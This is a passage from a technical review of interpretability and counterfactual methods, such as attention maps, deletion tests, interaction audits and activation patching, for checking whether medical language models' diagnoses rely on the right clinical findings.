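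The labels come from another language model, Claude. Yan and colleagues manually checked 100 of them and describe the agreement as consistent with earlier work, but give no figure. More importantly, Claude labeled the sentences that *support* the summary, not those the summarizing model relied on. A high F1 score therefore shows only that attention points to relevant text. When a model paraphrases a sentence, it probably relied on that sentence, but Yan and colleagues did not test this by deleting source sentences. They call the link "correlational, not causal".

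### Detecting unsupported sentences

Yan and colleagues expected a model to spread its attention more widely when it makes something up, which would lower the groundedness score. Claude labelled about 38% of each model's summary sentences as only partly supported or unsupported. For HuatuoGPT, the groundedness score separated these sentences from supported ones with an AUC of 0.77, about the same as the stronger similarity model (0.76). For Qwen3, the AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the similarity model.

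Even 0.59 may be too high, because Yan and colleagues tried six methods of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each model, apparently choosing and testing it on the same sentences. A hospital would have to choose a method before knowing which sentences were wrong. Qwen3's reported result used the maximum score. With the mean, which was best for HuatuoGPT, Qwen3's AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

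Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. In a set of 3,000 sentences, about 490 of the 600 withheld would be unsupported, so a doctor who reviewed them would usually find a problem. But about 660 of the 2,400 sentences shown without a warning, more than a quarter, would also be unsupported. Doctors could use the score to decide what to check first, but they couldn't safely skip the remaining sentences.

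Yan and colleagues attribute HuatuoGPT's better results to its medical training. The two models also come from different generations of Qwen, so other differences could be responsible. Comparing HuatuoGPT with the model it was built from would isolate the effect of medical training.

Attention has also helped to find evidence for answers to patients' questions. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that selects passages from clinical notes by using attention and grouping similar sentences. This combination worked better than the team's other approaches. As with summaries, the goal is to find text that directly supports a statement.

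### Why diagnosis is a harder case

Most summary sentences restate something in the source. To write "Lipase was normal", a model has to retrieve the lipase result, and the heads that do this will probably attend to that result as the model writes the sentence. When a diagnosis such as "appendicitis" does not appear in the record, the model has to infer it by combining findings, including evidence against other diagnoses. It can do much of this in the vectors of earlier tokens, before it writes the first token of the answer.

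A groundedness score based on the largest single share of attention could even favour the wrong diagnosis. For example, a model might correctly answer "Appendicitis" with 1.2% of its averaged attention on the location of the pain, 1.0% on the fever, 1.0% on the white cell count and 0.8% on the normal lipase, which gives a score of 0.012. Another model might answer "Pancreatitis" with 3% of its attention on the word "lipase", without taking into account that the result is normal, and score 0.030. With a threshold of 0.015, the software would flag the correct diagnosis but not the incorrect one. Concentrated attention is a reasonable sign of support when the answer should come from one sentence, but a good diagnosis often needs evidence from several.

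Even in summaries, finding the right source didn't guarantee a correct statement. ClinTrace's citations exactly matched Claude's for 2,477 of HuatuoGPT's sentences, but only 63% of these were fully supported. The other 37% may include sentences for which neither ClinTrace nor Claude found a source. (The Qwen3 figures contain an error or cover different sentences, because support rates of 58% for correctly cited sentences and 42% for the rest can't average to the 62.2% reported overall.) Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions about images often attended to the part of the image that contained the answer and still answered wrongly.

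The chest X-ray reports could show how far the success with summaries extends. Some sentences in an Impression repeat a finding, such as fluid around a lung, while others draw a conclusion, such as heart failure, from several findings. Yan and colleagues report one result for both kinds together. Separating them, and deleting the cited findings to see whether the sentence changes, would test attention on a task much closer to diagnosis. Attention will probably be a better guide to the repeated findings than to the conclusions, because in Jain and Wallace's diabetes result it was hardest to replace when a few words were nearly enough to determine the answer.

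## Removing or changing parts of the record to test reliance

Researchers can check whether an attention map reflects what a model relies on by deleting or changing a finding, keeping the rest of the record the same, and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

The simplest version deletes one segment at a time. *AttriBoT* defines the leave-one-out score of segment s as

**score(s) = log p(answer | full record) − log p(answer | record without s)**

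Suppose a model reads the invented emergency note and gives "Appendicitis" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 when "Lipase normal" is removed. The score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.60, or 0.41. "Appendicitis" is still the most likely answer, so a researcher who looked only at the final diagnosis would miss the effect of the lipase result.

### Evidence Sensitivity

The leave-one-out score follows a single answer. In *MEDSYN*, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of all the possible answers with and without a piece of evidence. Their measure, Evidence Sensitivity, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

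**JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q)**

P is the probability of each diagnosis with the evidence and Q is its probability without it. With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. For the lipase result and two diagnoses, the calculation is:

| Diagnosis | P | Q | M | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
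| Appendicitis | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.237 | −0.193 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.132 | 0.271 |
| Sum | | | | 0.105 | 0.078 |

The Evidence Sensitivity is 0.091, the average of the two sums. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would change the diagnosis but score only 0.0003, so it makes sense to report changed diagnoses as well.

The measure also doesn't show which diagnosis a finding supports. If deleting the normal lipase *raised* the probability of appendicitis from 0.60 to 0.90, the score would again be 0.091, even though this model would be treating a normal result as evidence for pancreatitis. Researchers therefore need to check which diagnosis gains probability. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) does this after deleting one symptom at a time. If the diagnosis changes, the new one should be a recognised alternative that fits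 the remaining symptoms.

### Comparing the deletion with a harmless edit

Almost any edit can change a model's answer, so a changed answer alone does not show that the model relied on the edited detail. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. The model also changed 14.1% of its answers when the team only paraphrased one sentence.

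The effect of an edit should be compared with that of a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, of about the same size. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that their paraphrases changed from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect triage advice. The study's edits had a larger effect than paraphrases of matching size in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which involved colourful language and the smaller of two models.

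A suitable comparison for the lipase result would be to reword a similar number of tokens elsewhere in the note. If the rewording accidentally changes the clinical meaning, the comparison would be too strict and could hide a real effect.

### Taking away the history and examination

Chen and colleagues used 398 English case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test models that read both text and images. The text gave the patient's history and physical examination, and the images showed laboratory results, scans and microscope slides. The models chose from four diagnoses. In one experiment the team removed the text, and in another they replaced it with random tokens of the same length.

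| Input | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 36.9% | 38.7% | 33.9% |
| Images only | 44.0% | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| Random text and images | 41.7% | 39.7% | 34.7% |

All three models have 7 billion parameters, and the first two are medical versions of the third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on the history and examination, which often fit several diagnoses, and too little on the images.

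The evidence for this is reasonably good for Lingshu, which diagnosed 28 more patients correctly without the text. That gain would be statistically significant unless removing the text switched more than about 200 answers between right and wrong, in either direction. Qwen2.5-VL's gains were two and three patients, which could easily be chance.

The design of the questions may also have made the text less useful than it would be in a hospital. Chen and colleagues asked a language model for wrong options that shared major features with the correct diagnosis but differed in subtle details. A history that would rule out most diseases could therefore fit all four options.

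The team also measured attention per token relative to the average (RAPT). Text tokens received more attention than image tokens, but replacing the text with random text narrowed the gap, and attention to the images rose most clearly in the deeper layers. The random text was as long as the original, so this is good evidence that the text's content, and not just the number of tokens, affects how much attention the images get.

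The extra attention to the images may not be what improved the diagnoses. Replacing the original text with random text also removes misleading details, which could raise accuracy even if attention to the images stayed the same. Attention shifted in a similar way in all three models, but with random text Lingshu gave 19 more correct answers, HuatuoGPT-Vision four more and Qwen2.5-VL three more. A more direct test would keep the original text and change only the attention weights.

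Chen and colleagues used Evidence Sensitivity to compare images with experts' written descriptions of them. Deleting a CT scan, for example, should change the model's answer about as much as deleting the description of that scan. But the same evidence often had a large effect in one form and almost none in the other. For microscope slides, the description had the larger effect in more than 70% of cases. This is partly expected, because an expert's description includes an interpretation that the model would otherwise have to work out from the image.

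They summarised the mismatch as

**gap = Σ (image sensitivity − text sensitivity)² / Σ (text sensitivity)²**

A model that ignored the images would have a gap of 1. The three models averaged 0.93 to 0.98, so their sensitivity to an image was almost unrelated to their sensitivity to its description. The models with smaller gaps were more accurate, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Telling the models to prioritize microscope slides narrowed the gap for those slides and raised accuracy by only one to six patients per model.

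### An audit of combinations of findings

A diagnosis often rests on findings that mean little separately. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) therefore tested combinations. The researchers split each case into evidence units, such as a symptom, a test result or a statement that a symptom was absent. They then showed the model different subsets of these units with the same lettered list of possible diagnoses.

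For a subset T, the model's preference for diagnosis d is its margin over the strongest competitor:

**v(T) = log p(d) − log p(best other diagnosis)**

The margin is positive when d is the model's first choice. The interaction of a set of findings S is

**I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S**

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of findings in each set. The formula removes the effects that smaller sets already explain. Suppose that the margins for appendicitis are:

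| Findings shown | Margin |
|---|---|
| neither | −0.5 |
| location of pain | 1.0 |
| normal lipase | 0.0 |
| both | 3.0 |

Alone, the location raises the margin by 1.5 and the normal lipase raises it by 0.5. Their interaction is 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.0 + (−0.5) = 1.5, so together they raise the margin by 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. If the two findings duplicated each other, the interaction would be negative.

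Liao and colleagues audited 500 cases from DDXPlus, which lists symptoms and history in structured form, and 200 each from CupCase and MedCase, which are written like case reports. They audited eight units per case in DDXPlus and six in the other two datasets, and calculated interactions among up to three units.

A large interaction isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sign of pneumonia *should* lower the margin for asthma. The team labelled each interaction automatically by whether its units supported the diagnosis, supported a competitor, reported an absence, described the patient's background or seemed irrelevant. On DDXPlus, the five models had these results:

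| Model | Accuracy | Support for the diagnosis | Conflict between diagnoses | Misuse of absent findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 74.0% | 42.2% | 44.4% | 1.2% |
| Med42-8B | 73.4% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 40.9% | 48.7% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.0% | 43.9% | 45.3% | 2.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 54.6% | 41.4% | 45.9% | 3.0% |

The last three columns are shares of total interaction strength. Support and conflict also accounted for nearly all of that strength on CupCase and MedCase, although the labels there were coarser.

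Liao and colleagues argue that accuracy differs from use of evidence, because ranking the models by accuracy gives a different order than ranking them by support or conflict. But in the last column, more accurate models generally had a smaller share of misuse, with only Qwen and MedGemma out of order. If the rankings of the five models by accuracy and by misuse were unrelated, they would match at least this closely about 4% of the time, so accuracy may be a better sign of sound evidence use than the paper suggests.

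### What the clinical reviewers found

Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing the model or the automatic label. All five agreed on 77% of them before discussing the rest. They found 111 interactions valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid:

| Automatic label | Valid | Questionable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the diagnosis | 29 | 1 | 0 |
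| Conflict between diagnoses | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Background or history | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse of an absent finding | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |

In some of the invalid interactions, "no recent travel" raised support for a diagnosis of allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome. In others, details about a rash or peeling skin supported a diagnosis of inguinal hernia or influenza. The 11 cases don't show how common such errors are, because the team deliberately included many suspicious interactions.

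The automatic label was wrong for 9 of the 20 interactions it marked as misuse. It marks any combination in which an absent finding raises support for a diagnosis, but this can be good reasoning. For example, the absence of a raised lipase makes appendicitis more likely relative to pancreatitis, and "no recent travel" could support a diagnosis of asthma if the main alternative were a tropical infection. Reviewers therefore need to see the competing diagnoses, as they did here.

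Scoring one finding at a time recovered none of the 11 invalid interactions, because a method that scores findings separately can't return a combination. Scoring pairs recovered four. This comparison favours the full audit, which returns combinations of up to three findings, because the team drew all 11 interactions from that audit's output.

Leave-one-out deletion can still detect that a finding matters. In the worked example, deleting the normal lipase from the full pair lowers the margin from 3.0 to 1.0. That drop of 2.0 is the sum of the finding's own effect, 0.5, and the pair's interaction, 1.5. Leave-one-out deletion would not separate the two, so it would not show how much of the model's reliance on the lipase depends on the location of the pain.

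### Whether suspicious findings change the diagnosis

An odd interaction may have little effect on the final answer, so Liao and colleagues also edited suspicious findings in otherwise complete cases. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered Qwen's margin for that disease by 9.50. With natural logarithms, this is a roughly 13,000-fold drop in relative probability, but Qwen's diagnosis stayed the same. BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13 and its diagnosis changed. Family history is relevant here, but the models may have been responding mainly to the name of the disease.

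Removing skin details from a hernia case increased the margin for hernia by 2.25, apparently because those details had supported competing diagnoses more than hernia. For lupus, which often affects the skin, removing them lowered the margin by 7.50, as expected.

A larger test covered 86 records. The team counted a change as strong if the edit moved the log-probability of the correct diagnosis by at least 0.5, moved its margin by at least 1.0, or changed its rank. When "no recent travel" had a strong interaction, editing it caused a strong change 11.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% when its interaction was weak. The edit changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in only 0.7% of tests with a strong interaction and 1.1% of tests with a weak one. The models' odd use of travel history therefore did little harm to the diagnosis in these cases.

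The results for skin details raise doubts about whether interaction strength indicates reliance. Strong changes occurred in 29.3% of tests on hernia cases with strong skin interactions and 27.8% of tests on cases with weak ones. The second group had only five records, so the comparison is uncertain, but it provides no evidence that the audit's scores predicted which edits would matter.

### Deleting a negative finding and asserting the positive

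Deleting "no chest pain" removes information about chest pain but doesn't tell the model that the patient has it. For "Lipase normal", researchers could compare deleting the phrase, replacing it with "Lipase: not specified" and replacing it with "Lipase very high". All three edits remove evidence against pancreatitis, and the last also adds evidence for it.

Deleting a finding and marking it "not specified" can give different results. When Liao and colleagues marked findings as "not specified" instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. Most of BioMistral's apparent misuse therefore depended on how the team hid the evidence. Checks with different prompts, different orders of the diagnoses and the "not specified" wording reduced one set of 300 suspicious interactions to 120 and raised the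 share that reviewers confirmed as invalid from 55% to 80%.

Edits can also make a finding stronger or weaker. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a language model negates, removes, inserts, intensifies, weakens or replaces the evidence for a diagnosis and leaves the rest of the case unchanged.

If an edit changes the correct diagnosis, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. *MamaBench* (2026) tests for this with pairs of cases in maternal and child health. Experts wrote each case, then changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it diagnoses the first case correctly and gives the same diagnosis for the second. A model that answered "Appendicitis" whether lipase was normal or very high might be fixated, but only if the rest of the record made pancreatitis the better answer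 after the edit.

### Repeated findings

Like ContextCite, leave-one-out deletion can underestimate the importance of a finding repeated in the record. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of methods that score one part of the input at a time.

The problem can also bias the tests used to compare attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that builds such a test by masking one element of a page at a time and discarding questions with ambiguous results. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once and 37% of those whose evidence had a copy. Methods could therefore look better on the test than they would on hospital records, where the same finding may appear in the history, the examination and the discharge summary.

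Deleting one mention of a finding may have little effect if the record repeats it or includes another finding that can support the same diagnosis. For example, fever and a raised white cell count both suggest inflammation, so either may be enough for the model. It helps to delete all mentions of a finding together, then delete related findings as a group.

### Unnatural text and the cost of testing

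Deleting parts of a record can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict long hospital stays for patients with kidney stones. They wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and randomly masked words to make 500 versions. The model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 of them, including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease."

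Miok and colleagues see such confidence in broken text as a fundamental flaw of deletion-based explanations. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining words still mention age, diabetes and chronic disease, which could all predict a long stay. The intact note was also unusual for a model trained only on kidney stone patients. But if a model's output depends on grammar as well as evidence, a deletion test will mix the two effects. Removing a complete sentence or laboratory line is safer than removing scattered words.

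The number of model runs grows quickly when segments are removed in combination. For a record with 30 segments, leave-one-out deletion takes 31 runs, testing every set of up to three segments takes 4,526, and testing every possible set takes more than a billion. If Li and colleagues' 263 outpatient records each had 30 segments, testing sets of up to three would take about 1.2 million runs per model. Using attention to choose a few candidate findings and testing only those would take fewer runs, but it would miss findings that the model relies on but attends to only weakly.

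When a closed model returns only text, researchers can still edit the record and count how often the diagnosis changes over repeated runs. Detecting small shifts this way takes many runs.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Researchers with access to a model's internals can leave the text intact and stop the model from attending to part of it. To block a sentence, they set all later positions' attention scores for it to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a weight of zero. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *EXCISE* with irrelevant sentences they had added to medical exam questions. One sentence, which mentioned that a patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, had led a model to choose "teardrop cells" instead of the correct "smudge cells".

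The team compared this with switching off attention heads that earlier work had linked to distraction. The table gives average accuracy for four models:

| Intervention | Added sentence suggests a wrong answer | Added sentence suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads switched off | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Attention to the sentence blocked | 64.4% | 65.0% |

A model that ignored the sentence would be equally accurate in both columns. Blocking attention came very close to this, and deleting the sentence gave the same accuracy. Switching off the heads appears to help in the first column, but the second column shows that it made the models avoid whatever answer the sentence suggested. Testing selected heads on only one kind of case can therefore mislead readers about what the heads do.

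Hong and colleagues also blocked each sentence in turn to find the one that most influenced the answer. When the added sentence had turned a right answer wrong, that sentence ranked first about 90% of the time. Choosing the sentence by averaged attention instead lowered accuracy by at least 2 points for two models. Moving the added sentence to the start or middle of the case also changed accuracy more with averaged attention (by up to 13.4 points) than with blocking (by at most 3.2).

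In ordinary questions, the most influential sentence was often a key clinical finding, and always blocking that sentence lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Because both good evidence and distractions can be influential, the full method blocks a sentence only if the model's internal vectors also suggest that it doesn't fit the rest of the case.

Blocking attention to a sentence removes its influence only if the block covers every later position. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention to a question only from the position where the model writes its answer, so the tokens in between could still attend to the question and pass on its content. Intermediate tokens could pass on a lipase result from a patient record in the same way, so low attention to the result from the final position doesn't show that the model isn't using it.

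### Patching activations

Another method, activation patching, copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Suppose a model answers "Appendicitis" for a note with "Lipase normal" and "Pancreatitis" for the same note with "Lipase high". Researchers rerun the second note, but at one layer they replace the vector at "high" with the vector at "normal" from the first run. If the answer changes to "Appendicitis", the copied vector carries information that can determine the diagnosis.

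A full patching search needs a separate run for every component (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). For a 22-token note and a model with 28 layers, patching each position in each layer takes 616 runs. The results can also depend on the prompts used, the size of the patched component and how change is measured (*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, 2026).

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to study how the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo represents a patient's gender. When asked to describe patients with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis, the model made at least 94% of them female. The team took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the name of the disease in one middle layer. The inserted activation didn't switch the patients' gender at its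 normal strength, but at twice that strength or more, every patient became male.

They used a similar method to assign a gender to hospital summaries from which they had removed gendered words, and this influenced the model's predictions of depression risk. They had to double the activation, which weakens the conclusion a little. The result shows that this part of the model *can* control the output, but the model may not produce such a strong activation on its own.

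### Anthropic's attribution graph of a diagnosis

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a diagnosis through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the right upper abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances", which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

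The team used a second network to break the model's activity into features, internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph then estimated how strongly each feature affected the others. Features for pregnancy and high blood pressure contributed most to features for preeclampsia, although the prompt did not contain that word. The preeclampsia features in turn promoted features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

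To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because it identifies an intermediate diagnosis and shows that the answer depends on it.

However, this is one textbook case, and the team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In another case, the model asked a patient with signs of heart failure about chest pain, and the graph didn't show whether the model was weighing heart failure against a heart attack. The graphs also take the model's attention weights as given, so they don't show why an attention head attended to the blood pressure.

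### Comparing attention with reliance

Measuring the attention to a finding and then deleting that finding from the record gives four possible results. The table illustrates them with invented records for which a model answers "Appendicitis". "Attended" means the finding receives a large share of the averaged attention when the model produces that answer.

If deleting a finding that the model attends to doesn't change its answer, researchers should check whether the finding appears elsewhere in the record before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

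| | Deleting the finding changes the answer | Deleting the finding doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | The record gives the location of the pain once, in the right lower abdomen. Without it, the model answers "Cholecystitis". | The record gives the location twice. The model attends mostly to the first mention, but the second is enough for the same diagnosis. |
| Not attended | Later tokens already carry the normal lipase result, so the model attends little to the result itself. Without it, the model answers "Pancreatitis". | The record mentions that the patient has not travelled recently. The model still answers "Appendicitis" without this information. |

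## Why relying on the right findings is not yet correct reasoning

If deleting the lipase result changes a model's diagnosis, the model relies on that result. The model may still reach the wrong diagnosis, or the right one for a poor reason. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, and another where partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one.

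### What correct reasoning requires

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes clinical reasoning as a process in which doctors gather and prioritise data, weigh possible diagnoses and plan treatment under uncertainty. When the record is fixed and the only task is to name a diagnosis, a model that reasons correctly has to:

- read each finding in the right direction
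- give it a weight that matches how well it separates the possible diagnoses
- combine it properly with the other findings and with how common each disease is
- keep the same answer when irrelevant details change

A model can attend to the right finding and still reason from it incorrectly. Suppose a patient has vague abdominal pain and a record that includes "appendix removed in 2015", which nearly rules out appendicitis. A model that has learned to associate the word "appendix" with appendicitis could attend to the note and answer "Appendicitis" because of it. Liao and colleagues' reviewers confirmed real errors of a similar kind, in which negative findings were misused.

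A model can also read every finding in the right direction but reach the wrong diagnosis because it misjudges how strong one of them is. Suppose a very high lipase favours pancreatitis over appendicitis by 4 to 1, and a fever favours appendicitis by 2 to 1. If the two diseases were equally likely beforehand, the findings together give odds of 2 to 1 for pancreatitis. A model that treats the lipase as evidence of only 1.5 to 1 gets odds of 0.75 to 1 for pancreatitis and answers "Appendicitis". It could do this with most of its attention on the lipase, because an attention weight doesn't determine how much a finding changes the diagnosis.

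Errors in combining findings are harder to spot. A raised white cell count and a raised C-reactive protein are both signs of inflammation and often occur together. Suppose each one alone triples the odds of appendicitis, but the two together multiply the odds by only 3.5. With starting odds of 1 to 5, the correct probability is 41%. A model that treats the findings as independent multiplies the odds by 9 and gets 64%.

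A correct diagnosis depends just as much on how common each disease is. Fuellen and colleagues hypothesize that attention heads match a patient's findings to the known symptoms of a disease but may not account for how common the disease is. If a rash is ten times as likely in a rare disease as in a common one, but the common disease is 100 times as frequent, a patient with the rash is still ten times as likely to have the common disease. Records rarely state how common a disease is, so there is usually no text about it for the model to attend to, and an attention map can't show whether the model took prevalence into account.

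Finally, a model could attend to the location of the pain every time and still answer "Appendicitis" when that is option A and "Cholecystitis" when the options are in a different order. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, measured how often such changes happen across 23 model configurations and 15 medical datasets. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When only the order of the options changed, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10.3% of its answers. Its accuracy moved by just 0.2 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the instability would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

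### Replacing the correct answer

A high exam score doesn't show that a model meets these requirements, since it may have learned which answers usually go with which descriptions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by taking 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them, and the team gave six models both versions of those 68 questions.

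All six models did worse on the changed questions, even though the prompt asked them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each got 18 to 25 fewer right.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. The large drops are good evidence that many of the original answers depended on seeing a familiar option. But a model might also reason correctly about the patient, fail to find the right treatment in the list and pick the closest match, because "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams.

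The smallest drop, DeepSeek-R1's drop of six correct answers, is also uncertain. It would be significant in an exact test only if none of the model's answers went from wrong to right. The published confidence intervals match whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so they may come from a different version of the test set.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) uses a better design, with two versions of each question. The first adds a "none" option but keeps the correct answer, which shows whether a model chooses "none" when it shouldn't. The second replaces the correct answer with "none".

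This check matters for *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which included 18 cases whose true diagnosis was missing from the options. A model called Laya chose "None of the above" in nine of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in four, Microsoft-Decision-1 in three, and the other models in none. But Laya also chose it in 32 of the 52 cases that listed the right diagnosis, so its higher count did not mean it was better at recognising a missing answer.

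### Newer models

Du and colleagues repeated the replacement test on 2,382 questions, and accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 configurations. Gemma4-31B's accuracy, for example, dropped from 82.3% to 65.9%, and the model identified the answer as missing in only 70.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The models could not write out their reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

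Models that do reason first seem to have improved. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four of them on MedQA:

| Model | Accuracy, original (100 questions) | Accuracy, answer replaced (same 100) | Wrong option chosen, answer replaced (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% | 9.3% |
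| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% | 7.7% |

The drops of 2 to 10 points are much smaller than the 9 to 38 points that Bedi and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the models that the correct answer might not be listed. However, Afrasyab's software replaced the answers automatically, whereas a clinician reviewed Bedi and colleagues' questions and accepted only 68 of 100. Some of the choices marked wrong in Afrasyab's test may therefore be defensible.

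Afrasyab also deleted the description of the patient, leaving only the question and the options, and added an option for "not enough information". The four models still chose one of the original options in 8.7% to 22.3% of the 300 questions. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Readiness* that leading models often guessed correctly without key inputs such as images. A model can't rely on a finding it never received, so a correct answer here must come from the wording of the question, the options or general medical knowledge.

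Another test removes the answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that this cut the average accuracy of twelve current models on three medical benchmarks from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If a model knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would score about 63%. The options must also help models recognise the right answer or rule out wrong ones. Ruling out diagnoses with evidence is a normal part of medicine, so the gap does not measure pattern matching alone.

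Word associations may be enough for a model to narrow down the possible diagnoses, but choosing between the last few requires the findings that distinguish them. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen2.5 model to score how predictable each proposed diagnosis was from the text of a case report. In about 90% of the lists they could evaluate, correct diagnoses were more predictable than the average wrong one. But the score did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the most predictable wrong one, and its overall AUC was only 0.67.

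### Attention during long chains of thought

A model can also reason well with little measured attention on the key finding, because later tokens may already carry the information. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes attention heads in Qwen3-8B that spread a newly introduced fact to many later tokens, and others that copy whole phrases forward.

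Reasoning models add a more visible route, because they often restate findings in their own text before they answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention in models that reason about images. On all four benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within roughly the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising and dominated the middle and late steps. A patient record is text rather than an image, but the same pattern seems likely if the model begins by summarising the findings.

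Some of this decline would happen even if the model attended equally to every token in the record and in its own output. For a 600-token record, the record's share of attention would fall from 92% after 50 generated tokens to 17% after 3,000. Researchers should therefore correct for length, for example with RAPT, before they conclude that a model has stopped using the record.

Researchers also need to trace attention through the model's own text. Suppose a model writes "Lipase is normal, so pancreatitis is unlikely" and answers "Appendicitis" 2,000 tokens later. When it answers, it puts 1% of its attention on the lipase result in the record and 20% on its earlier sentence. While writing that sentence, it put half of its attention on the lipase result. Tracing attention back through the sentence adds another 10% (0.20 × 0.50), which a map of the final step would not show.

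*Think Clearly* (2025) found that the marker at the end of a model's reasoning tends to attend strongly to the parts that contribute to the answer and weakly to redundant ones. Researchers could begin such a trace at this marker, find the sentences it attends to most, and then check which findings the model attended to while writing them. This method has the same weaknesses as attention rollout, and it also assumes that the written reasoning affects the answer.

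### Written reasoning as an alternative

A written explanation can state inferences that an attention map can't show, such as "the normal lipase makes pancreatitis unlikely". Readers can check whether the inference is medically sound, but they can't tell from the text whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5's explanations on an orthopaedic exam were usually good when its answers were correct, though a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. The good explanations are plausible, but they may not be faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness by intervening, because graders can't judge it from the output alone.

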